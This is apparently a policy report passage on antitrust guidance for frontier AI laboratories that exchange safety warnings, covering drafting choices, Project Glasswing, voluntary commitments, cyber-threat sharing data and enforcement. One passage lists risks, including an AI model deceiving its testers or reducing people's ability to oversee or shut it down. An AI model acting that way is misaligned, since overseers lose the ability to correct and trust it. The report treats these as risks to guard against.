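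| Excluded conduct | "Anything that could affect competition" | No finding about a model's abilities qualifies | "Price fixing" | Shared release dates qualify |
| Procedural safeguards | "Counsel must approve every message" | Urgent warnings arrive late | "Reasonable precautions" | Companies may learn only in court what was reasonable |
| Participation | "Companies that existing members admit" | Members can keep rivals out | "Any developer that asks" | Attackers can obtain working jailbreaks |
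| Record-keeping | "A transcript of every conversation" | Thieves and plaintiffs both gain a rich source | "Appropriate records" | A company cannot prove what it left out |
| Review date | "Expires after one year" | Cooperation stops if officials miss the date | "Remains in force indefinitely" | The text outlives the facts behind it |

The clauses also depend on each other. The bill covers any "non-Federal entity", including laboratories, evaluators and hosting companies, and relies on its definitions of risk and purpose to prevent abuse. This approach seems better than a list of approved companies, which would be out of date within months.

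### Why market shares are a poor test

A limit on market share is based on the assumption that small companies cannot do much harm together, because customers will go elsewhere if two of them raise their prices. This is sensible for most industries, but in frontier AI the companies with the most dangerous models are usually also the ones with the most customers.

Suppose five laboratories hold 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a market. ICLE's 25% limit for research would exclude from the safe harbour any joint project involving either of the two largest, whose findings the others most need. The three smallest could work in pairs but not all together, because their combined share is 30%. ICLE's two-year grace period would not help the two largest, because it protects only projects that started below the limit.

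The real market may be even more concentrated. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by any reasonable measure, including market share. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post, in which he argued that the two companies could slow down without anyone's permission. He gave no figures, and the shares depend on how an agency defines the market. One laboratory may lead in programming tools but have few ordinary chatbot users. Its lawyers would have to settle the market definition first, much as they would have had to count outside researchers under the 2000 guidelines.

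Market concentration still affects how much harm an exchange can do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), wants safe harbours that depend on both the nature of the collaboration and the participants' market power. Drafters could account for market power without a cut-off by asking more of large companies. For example, two startups might exchange findings about unreleased models under a simple confidentiality agreement, while two market leaders would need an intermediary. For a simple warning about a jailbreak, the content matters much more than who sends it, which is presumably why ICLE drops its own limits for technical threat information.

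### Risks, information and purpose

The Competitive Enterprise Institute has good reason to want more than the 2014 cybersecurity statement, which it considers too narrow for jailbreaks and data poisoning. But its proposal goes too far by including hallucinations. Customers choose between models partly by how often the output is false, so two laboratories that jointly planned to reduce hallucinations could be deciding how good their products need to be. A warning between laboratories about one hidden cause of false medical advice would be easier to defend.

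The bill avoids this by listing six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company under their control, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
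4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, test, restrict or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The risk to oversight is the most useful addition to the 2014 statement. It covers a model that deceives its testers even if no attack has occurred, and it applies during training and testing as well as after release. The list also treats distillation fairly sensibly. It would cover a Chinese developer that copies a model's cyberattack skills if the threat to national security is significant, but probably not an American startup that copies a model's ability to write marketing text. But none of the six categories clearly includes a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user to harm himself. Guidance could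 add serious injury to individuals without covering every complaint about quality.

A list of examples defines covered information better than a general description, as long as the guidance makes clear that other items can qualify. For distillation, Just Security cites a useful list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that companies can compare without reading the text). The Competitive Enterprise Institute suggests drawing on technical publications by government agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. An antitrust agency that referred to the current edition would not have to rewrite its guidance whenever researchers discovered a new type of attack.

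Some of this information is about people, such as an account indicator that identifies a customer or a jailbreak report that contains a user's conversation. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, urged the agencies to consider privacy protections in any new guidance because companies that combine data without adequate safeguards can harm consumers. The clause on information could require the sender to remove personal details unless the recipient needs them to find the attacker.

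Purpose is harder to define. The bill protects an exchange only if its "exclusive purpose" is to deal with a covered risk, although it allows an insubstantial part of the action to have other purposes. A company would have to prove this in court on the balance of probabilities. That seems manageable for a warning about a bioweapons jailbreak, but it could be difficult for an exchange about distillation, which Just Security presents as a main reason for the bill. A plaintiff could argue that protecting sales is more than an insubstantial part of the purpose.

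Drafters could avoid much of the argument over whether a company was motivated mainly by public safety or profit by basing the guidance on what companies share and how they use it. An agency can read a warning and check who received it and whether the recipient needed each detail to fix the problem.

### What the text should exclude

Abbott, whom the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes with approval, would exclude four things: naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers; restrictions unrelated to the project's legitimate aims; rules that shut others out without a technical or investment-based reason; and exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the project does not need. The last exclusion is more practical than a complete ban on sensitive information, because the main content of a warning may be a sensitive finding about an unreleased model.

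The bill's list is less suitable for guidance. Where companies share information or assistance, it rules out price fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. It does not mention customer lists or plans for future competition, both of which the 2015 cybersecurity act excludes. The list also does not apply to agreements on delay, which have to pass the test of exclusive purpose instead. An agency that copied the list would leave out the facts a rival most wants to know, such as when a training run will finish, so it should explicitly name training schedules and release dates.

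Abbott also suggests a limit based on timing. In his comment for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, he argues for protecting joint research before companies turn it into products, provided they do not unnecessarily restrain later competition. This limit suits a shared test suite, but it would be a poor general limit for safety work because many jailbreaks turn up only after millions of people have started using a model.

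### Safeguards in the order a company would use them

The first safeguard is to remove commercial detail before sharing any information. Suppose an engineer writes: "Our next model, due in March, gave usable advice on making a toxin in 30% of tests. The repair will take six weeks, and our largest customer has postponed its contract." A reviewer could change this to: "A training method that rewards very detailed answers can make a model give usable advice on making a toxin. The attached test detects the problem." The recipient can still act on the second message, which omits the launch date, the score, the repair time and the customer. The training method may be a trade secret, but the sender can decide whether to reveal it.

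At the receiving company, a clean team that has no role in product decisions reads the message. The bill has a similar but less specific requirement for "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses of the information. Guidance could describe what the agencies would consider reasonable for companies of different sizes. A startup with 15 employees may have nobody who works only on safety, so it could use an outside expert or accept only messages from which the sender has removed all commercial detail.

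A neutral intermediary can do the removal and hide the sender's identity, but only if the participants trust it. Independence has already become a political issue. Sacks disputes that METR, the evaluator Amodei mentioned in his pacing essay, is independent of Anthropic. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, points to funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Neither shows that METR's findings were biased. Guidance could still require an intermediary to publish its funding sources and its staff's ties to participants, and to assign another reviewer where there is a conflict of interest.

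Lawyers are most useful before an urgent call, when they can approve a form with spaces for the technique, the types of model it affects and the test that detects it, but none for dates or customers. At scheduled meetings, they can stop a conversation that turns to product launches. If guidance required a lawyer on every call, researchers who found a flaw at a weekend would probably wait until Monday to share it.

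Each company then decides for itself what to do. It may tell the sender that it has repaired the flaw, so that nobody publishes the details too early, but it should not say how the repair affects its launch. Security researchers often agree on a date for publishing a flaw so that everyone has time to fix it first. A clause that prohibited "agreements on timing" would also prohibit this, so the text should refer specifically to the timing of model releases. Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and keep their decisions independent.

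### Who may join, and the case of Project Glasswing

Like the Frontier Model Forum, Project Glasswing is a safety arrangement that leaves out some companies. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and it is the subject of the fullest public argument about exclusion.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided not to release it to everyone. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners that could use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, promised a public report within 90 days, and expected partners to share information and best practices "to the extent they're able".

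Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket later that month, warned that the project could violate the Sherman Act. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors had the same chance, and CrowdStrike would have an advantage over security companies outside the group. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not in the group, and nobody had explained how Anthropic decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She also recalled that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, and that its later release did not lead to the large-scale harms OpenAI had feared.

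Her point about information sharing is stronger than her point about exclusion. She describes a collective decision to keep others out, which could amount to a boycott. But Anthropic's announcement describes Anthropic giving access to its own model, and a company can usually choose its customers. It would be different if the partners had a say in who else could join. The sharing among partners does involve competitors, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell rival security products and Google competes with Anthropic.

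The project also helped companies outside it. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Some were in open-source software, so other companies that use it benefit once its maintainers repair them. A small browser company outside the project would still have had no help with its own code.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Singh publicly, but it has since widened access. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements. In October it opened a programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. This addresses part of the complaint about unclear membership, although Anthropic still judges the applications. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually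 be the best place for such work.

Singh suggests that the Justice Department examine projects of this kind through a business review rather than ban them. The review would cover the scope of the exchange, how long exclusive access lasts and what partners may use the model for. Guidance could include the same points in its clause on participation. It could recommend published entry criteria, a written reason for each refusal, a decision by someone who does not compete with the applicant, and an end date for any head start.

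Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall a model after release or stop users from removing its safeguards. A rule that members must be able to repair their models after release would exclude all of these developers, though it might sound like a reasonable safety condition. It would also benefit companies that sell closed models, whose greatest long-term competitive threat may be open models, according to The American Conservative. A better rule would require members to be able to keep a warning confidential and act on it before their next release. Open-weight developers need early warning of flaws more than anyone, because they cannot fix a model once they have released it.

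Standards can exclude companies even when membership is open. As aicentral notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Huijts suggests in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that EU law may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they do not make it harder for companies to enter the market or grow. Drafters could include a request that participants show that a smaller developer can afford to meet each standard.

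### Records and a review date

A company needs records that show what it shared without creating a library of attacks. For many of the flaws that Mythos discovered and that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw without revealing them. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they produce the same code. A laboratory could similarly send a hash of each warning to an intermediary and store the original securely. If a plaintiff later claimed that the warning had included a launch date, the laboratory could prove what it sent. Staff should also write a brief note of each phone call, because the hash would not prove what people said.

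An agency should set a review date but keep the text in force until it publishes a replacement. Annual review seems about right, given how quickly models change. If the agencies narrowed the guidance, they could adapt ICLE's grace period and give companies that had followed the old version a few months to change their arrangements, except where an exchange was doing serious harm.

The review should include state attorneys general. Those of 11 states and the District of Columbia sent the agencies a joint comment on the planned guidelines, as the law firm Wiley reports in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). If state attorneys general endorsed guidance on AI safety, laboratories would have less reason to fear a state lawsuit over conduct that the federal agencies accept.

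### An illustrative clause and four cases

No agency has proposed the clause below. It is an illustration of how a reasonable-sounding text can go wrong.

> **Illustrative clause, first version.** The agencies do not ordinarily expect to challenge AI model developers that exchange information, test each other's models or take joint measures to reduce a serious risk from their models, provided they do not exchange prices, costs or customer details.

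Two laboratories, A and B, rely on it in four situations:

- **Jailbreak report.** A sends B a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, and adds that it has postponed its March launch to repair the flaw.
- **Pre-release evaluation.** A lets B's safety researchers test an unreleased model for two weeks. They tell B's product managers that the model is mediocre, and the managers cancel a price cut.
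- **Shared release date.** A and B agree to launch on the same day, so that neither has to cut its safety tests short.
- **Joint refusal to release.** A and B agree to hold back any model that fails a bioweapons test until both have working safeguards.

The clause should protect sharing the jailbreak but not the news about the launch. It should protect the evaluation only if B's product managers do not see the results. It should not protect the shared date or the joint refusal, because both are output restrictions, which guidance cannot make lawful. The first version protects the launch news because its exclusions do not mention launch dates. It also protects the evaluation no matter who sees the results, and its words "joint measures" are broad enough to cover both agreements.

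> **Illustrative clause, second version.** The agencies do not ordinarily expect to challenge developers of AI models that share technical information about a serious risk from those models, or test each other's models for such a risk, if:
>
> - they share only what the recipient reasonably needs to understand, detect or reduce the risk;
> - the recipient uses it only for that purpose and keeps it from staff who decide on prices, products or release dates; and
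> - each developer decides for itself how to respond.
>
> This clause does not cover exchanges of prices, costs, customer details, training schedules or release dates, or any agreement to set a release date or to delay, limit or refuse the release of a model.

This version correctly excludes the shared date and the joint refusal. It also removes protection from the evaluation as described, because the product managers saw the results. But it creates a problem for the jailbreak report. If B's security team finds that the jailbreak also works on B's own next model, the team has to warn whoever decides on B's launch, but the clause forbids this. B could therefore lose its protection for acting on the warning, but keep it if it released a dangerous model.

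A careful evaluation also carries more legal risk than it should. Even if B's researchers tell nobody about the results, they know from the request that A's model is nearly ready, and a cautious lawyer might call that an exchange about a release date. The text also leaves unclear how the agencies would view A and B each holding back a model after learning of the same danger, without agreeing to do so. Three more sentences would deal with these problems.

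> **Additions for the third version.** Safety staff may tell the people who decide on their own company's releases about faults in its models and the repairs needed. Protection is not lost merely because a recipient can infer from a test that another developer's model is close to release, provided that the recipient keeps the inference from staff who decide on prices, products or release dates. The agencies will not infer an agreement merely because several developers delay or withhold models after receiving the same information.

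B's security team can now stop its own launch without telling management anything about A's plans, and a careful evaluation keeps its protection. The word "merely" in the last sentence means that the agencies could still use any messages A and B exchanged about a common date as evidence. "Serious risk" also needs a definition, and the bill's six categories, plus serious injury to individuals, would be a good start.

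The U.S. Senate bill would treat the joint refusal differently. A and B could lawfully agree to hold back their models if they notified the Justice Department first and could prove that they did so exclusively to reduce the bioweapons risk. They would not need the department's approval, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might not know why a model was late. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance because a less careful developer would take the lead. The agencies cannot copy this part into guidance, because guidance would not prevent A's and B's customers from suing both companies for treble damages.

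## Whether laboratories follow guidance, and what happens when they do not

Even a well-drafted clause removes only one reason for not sending a warning. No laboratory has to send one, and no agency can punish a laboratory merely for ignoring guidance. Governments have therefore also asked AI companies to cooperate, and since 2023 most of the leading companies have signed at least one such request. On the evidence so far, they readily take easy, visible steps, such as joining a forum, but do less when a step requires them to give something up.

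### What governments have asked for

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, and to test major new models with help from outside experts. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments.

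The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would mainly serve operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. A year later the Treasury Department had a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in which companies and agencies jointly find and patch software vulnerabilities. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle depends on the legal protections of the 2015 cybersecurity act.

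The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to let independent evaluators examine them, with some exceptions, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. This gives companies a much stronger reason to follow the code than an ordinary request would. But their main reporting duties under the code are to the authorities, so a company could fulfil them without warning a rival.

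President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). None of the four requires a company to share information about a flaw or test a competitor's model, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

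| Company | 2023 commitments | EU code's safety chapter (by August 2025) | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

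Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Nvidia and SpaceXAI do not. The companies that meet under the accord therefore differ from those that already exchange warnings, and a standard agreed in one group will not automatically reach the other.

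Competitors also meet regularly under the accord to agree on standards, so these meetings need the same antitrust precautions as any other talks between rivals.

The main result reported by early December was a timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, who agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The signatories also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. None of the reported deadlines concerns information sharing.

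### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

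Four of the questions were about information sharing.

| Question | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Has it joined a forum or similar channel? | 16 |
| Has it shared non-public information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does its forum share information on risks? | 7 |
| Has it shared non-public information with the government? | 2 |

The average for information sharing was also 53%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic received full marks. Every company passed the first question simply by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Without that question, the average falls to about 38%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last question, because they had signed memoranda that let the institute test their models.

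The study probably underestimates sharing in some cases. The companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments, so a company that privately warned its rivals about a flaw could score zero for it. This matters more for information sharing than for most of the other commitments, because companies can often give a warning only if it stays confidential. The scores also predate the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. On the other hand, a company could earn points for belonging to a channel without showing that it had sent anything useful through it.

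The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. For example, it gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The large difference between joining a forum and sharing with government seems reliable, but a difference of a few points between two companies does not.

In an earlier review, which Wang and colleagues summarise, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the first year. Six replied. The review found more evidence of progress on testing and on watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, than on information sharing. The two reviews used different methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that sharing did lag behind.

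It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But all six signed in the first round, and the researchers suspect that early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company might have tested its models anyway and listed the tests as evidence that it kept its promise. Comparing each company's practices before and after it signed, and with those of companies that never signed, would give a better answer.

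The promises were easy to keep because their wording was vague. A company can "work toward" sharing information indefinitely. Meta claimed credit for sharing because it had published information about its models' abilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as completion, vary with a company's role, and require public progress reports.

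The 2026 accord only partly improves on this. It gives Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, the same four tasks as OpenAI, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both truthfully say that an auditor had approved their controls, even if one audit was much stricter. The deadlines added in December help more, because outsiders can at least ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

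### What happened when companies could share cyber threats

Cybersecurity has a longer record of information sharing, and companies had strong legal protection from the start. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the US government set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary system through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attack in real time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, gives counts of participants and shared items.

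| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The Act was in force throughout this period, so a loss of legal protection cannot explain the decline.

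The 2024 recovery in volume came almost entirely from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March. It added more than four million items to each of two collections, or 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. All other participants together contributed roughly two million items, far below the total for 2020. A single participant also contributed heavily to the earlier collapse, a federal agency that stopped sharing in 2022. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns.

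Companies also had practical reasons to lose interest. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes a review covering 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing but the information was not always good enough to help participants identify and stop a threat. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) had already recommended more sharing by participants, system upgrades and more staff for training and outreach. According to The Record, a later review found that the agency lacked a strategy for recruiting and keeping companies that supply information.

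These problems reinforce each other. A company that receives a long list of suspicious addresses with no explanation has to work out which ones matter. If it rarely finds anything useful, it has little reason to spend staff time sending good information back, and the list gets worse for everyone. Legal protection makes it safer to send information but doesn't make the list more useful.

The decline does not prove that American companies share less overall, because the Act also protects exchanges through industry groups and directly between companies, which the government's system does not count. Several inspectors general judged sharing under the Act adequate in a joint report summarised by Mondaq, although they found barriers. Only 10 of the 135 participants the DHS watchdog approached about the automated system gave feedback. They called it useful, but they may well have been the most satisfied.

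DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and others were asking Congress to extend the protection to 2035. The current extension runs only until 11 December 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that such short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. If the agency published monthly totals, researchers could see whether companies sent less information during the Act's two lapses, in the autumn of 2025 and early in 2026, when the protection was missing.

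Most plausibly, legal protection helps companies share information but is not enough to keep them sharing. For AI laboratories, this makes the quality of warnings more important than their number. A jailbreak report that explains the technique and includes a test is more useful than thousands of blocked account names. A group of six companies also depends heavily on each member, as the cyber system did on its largest contributors.

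### When guidance changes a laboratory's choice

A laboratory that warns a rival about a flaw spends staff time on the warning, admits that its own model had the flaw, and spares the rival the work of finding the same flaw. The rival gets most of the benefit. Guidance reduces the legal risk of sending the warning but does not remove these other disincentives.

Suppose two laboratories each discover one flaw a month that also affects the other's models. The figures below are invented, and could be in units of $100,000:

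- Receiving a warning is worth 10.
- Sending one costs 5 in staff time, reputation and lost advantage.
- The legal risk of sending one costs a further 6 without guidance and 2 with it. Some risk remains because private plaintiffs can still sue.

| What the laboratories do | Result without guidance | Result with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Both send warnings | −1 each | +3 each |
| Only one sends a warning | Sender −11, recipient +10 | Sender −7, recipient +10 |
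| Neither sends a warning | 0 each | 0 each |

If the laboratories will never deal with each other again, guidance makes no difference. When its rival sends a warning, a laboratory gets 10 by staying silent and 3 by sending one too. When its rival stays silent, it loses 7 by sending a warning and nothing by staying silent. Each laboratory therefore stays silent, even though both would be better off if both sent warnings.

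Now suppose the laboratories have a standing arrangement in which a laboratory that stops sending warnings also stops receiving them, so either both share or neither does. Without guidance, sharing leaves each laboratory worse off by 1 a month, and neither wants the arrangement. Guidance turns that loss into a gain of 3 a month for each, which gives both a reason to join.

A laboratory in the arrangement could still cheat by staying silent for a month while its rival shares. It would gain 7 that month and lose 3 in every later month. After three more months it would be worse off than if it had shared, so cheating benefits it only if it expects the arrangement to end soon or the rival not to notice. A rival could easily fail to notice, because nobody outside a laboratory knows which flaws it has found. The rival may find out later, for instance when an outside researcher publishes a jailbreak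 that the laboratory turns out to have fixed months earlier.

Guidance can also fail in a standing arrangement if the other costs of sharing are too high. These costs might be 9 instead of 5 for a finding about an unreleased model, because sharing it reveals the sender's next product. Each laboratory would then lose 1 a month even with guidance. By contrast, sharing an attack signature might carry a legal risk of only 1, so each laboratory would gain 4 a month without any new guidance.

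The example leaves out some reasons for sharing. A disaster at one laboratory could lead to public anger or strict laws that hurt the whole industry, and some researchers want to prevent harm. If these reasons were strong enough, a laboratory would send a warning without expecting anything back. The example also treats the laboratories as equals. A small company with few researchers may need warnings often and seldom have one to give, so a strict rule of exchange would shut out the company that most needs help. Members could accept other contributions from it, such as checking whether a reported jailbreak works on its own models.

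The simplest way to reduce the remaining burden of sharing warnings may be to make them easier to write. A common form and a shared severity scale would save time, and an intermediary that hides the sender's name would reduce embarrassment. These measures would help even if the legal risk stayed the same.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A laboratory that publicly promises to follow guidance and then doesn't may have misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions.

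Precise promises are easier for researchers to check and for the FTC to enforce. Suppose a laboratory tells business customers that it reports every serious flaw to other developers within three days, but internal records show that it reported none. A bank that chose the model partly because of that promise would have been misled. A promise to "work toward" sharing is much harder to enforce, because almost any activity fulfils it and few customers would base their choice of chatbot on it.

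On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material. The agency could compare these to check whether the companies' advertising matched their practice.

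The inquiry does not cover whether the companies kept their promises to the White House or shared enough with each other. At the beginning of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House task force on AI, some of whose members met the accord's signatories in December. His membership could help the agency notice a broken promise, but he might also hesitate to discredit an accord that the President had signed.

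State attorneys general can bring similar cases without waiting for the federal government. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but the suits show that a company's public statements on safety can be used as evidence against it.

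The threat of a deception case may lead careful lawyers to recommend vaguer wording or no signature at all, because a company that makes no commitment cannot break one. Companies that stay out of an accord then face less legal risk than those that join and fall short. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring the same basic disclosures from every large developer, whether or not it has signed an accord.

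Investigations may also discourage laboratories from writing down what went wrong. A detailed incident report is useful to a rival's safety team, but the FTC could demand a copy. The 2015 cybersecurity act partly addresses this by restricting how regulators may use information that companies share under it, as Mondaq notes. Antitrust guidance offers no such protection. A laboratory that had just been subpoenaed would have good reason to ask its lawyers before sending the next report, even one with no commercial value.

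### State laws, contracts and membership

California can enforce voluntary promises more directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer decides much of what goes into the framework, including how it uses outside evaluators. Once the framework is public, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a laboratory promised in its framework to warn other developers of certain flaws, that voluntary practice would therefore become a legal obligation.

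However, the laboratory can later remove the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue, although an official finding that it ignored its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers. The law seems most useful for stopping a laboratory from quietly abandoning a practice it still advertises, and less useful when a laboratory never adopts the practice.

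Governments can also set conditions as customers. A US agency buying access to a model could require the supplier to take part in a warning exchange and to confirm each year that it had done so. If the supplier knowingly lied in that confirmation to get paid, it could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The requirement would only affect companies that want government business, and an agency that badly needed a particular model might not insist on it. The requirement should also specify what suppliers have to share, or they could satisfy it as easily as they satisfied the 2023 commitment to join a forum.

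A private forum can penalise members that never contribute by no longer sending them warnings. This rule made sharing worthwhile in the payoff example, and it needs no regulator. But it leaves the excluded company's customers exposed to flaws that its competitors know about, and the company could complain that its rivals had organised a boycott. A forum could limit both problems by delaying only routine material for members that don't contribute and still sending everyone urgent warnings.

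Publicity can work without legal power if outsiders have something to check. Anthropic has published a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model for other companies, although it does not prove that Anthropic met its commitments. They also describe research which found that an older index, which scores technology companies on users' rights, gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This is evidence about campaigners more than about how companies responded.

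A useful public report on information sharing would state how many warnings each laboratory sent and received, how many led to a repair, and how long the repairs took. An intermediary could check the figures against its own records without publishing the flaws. Reporting only counts would encourage laboratories to send many trivial warnings, as the millions of items in the cyber-threat system illustrate, so recipients should also say which warnings they used.
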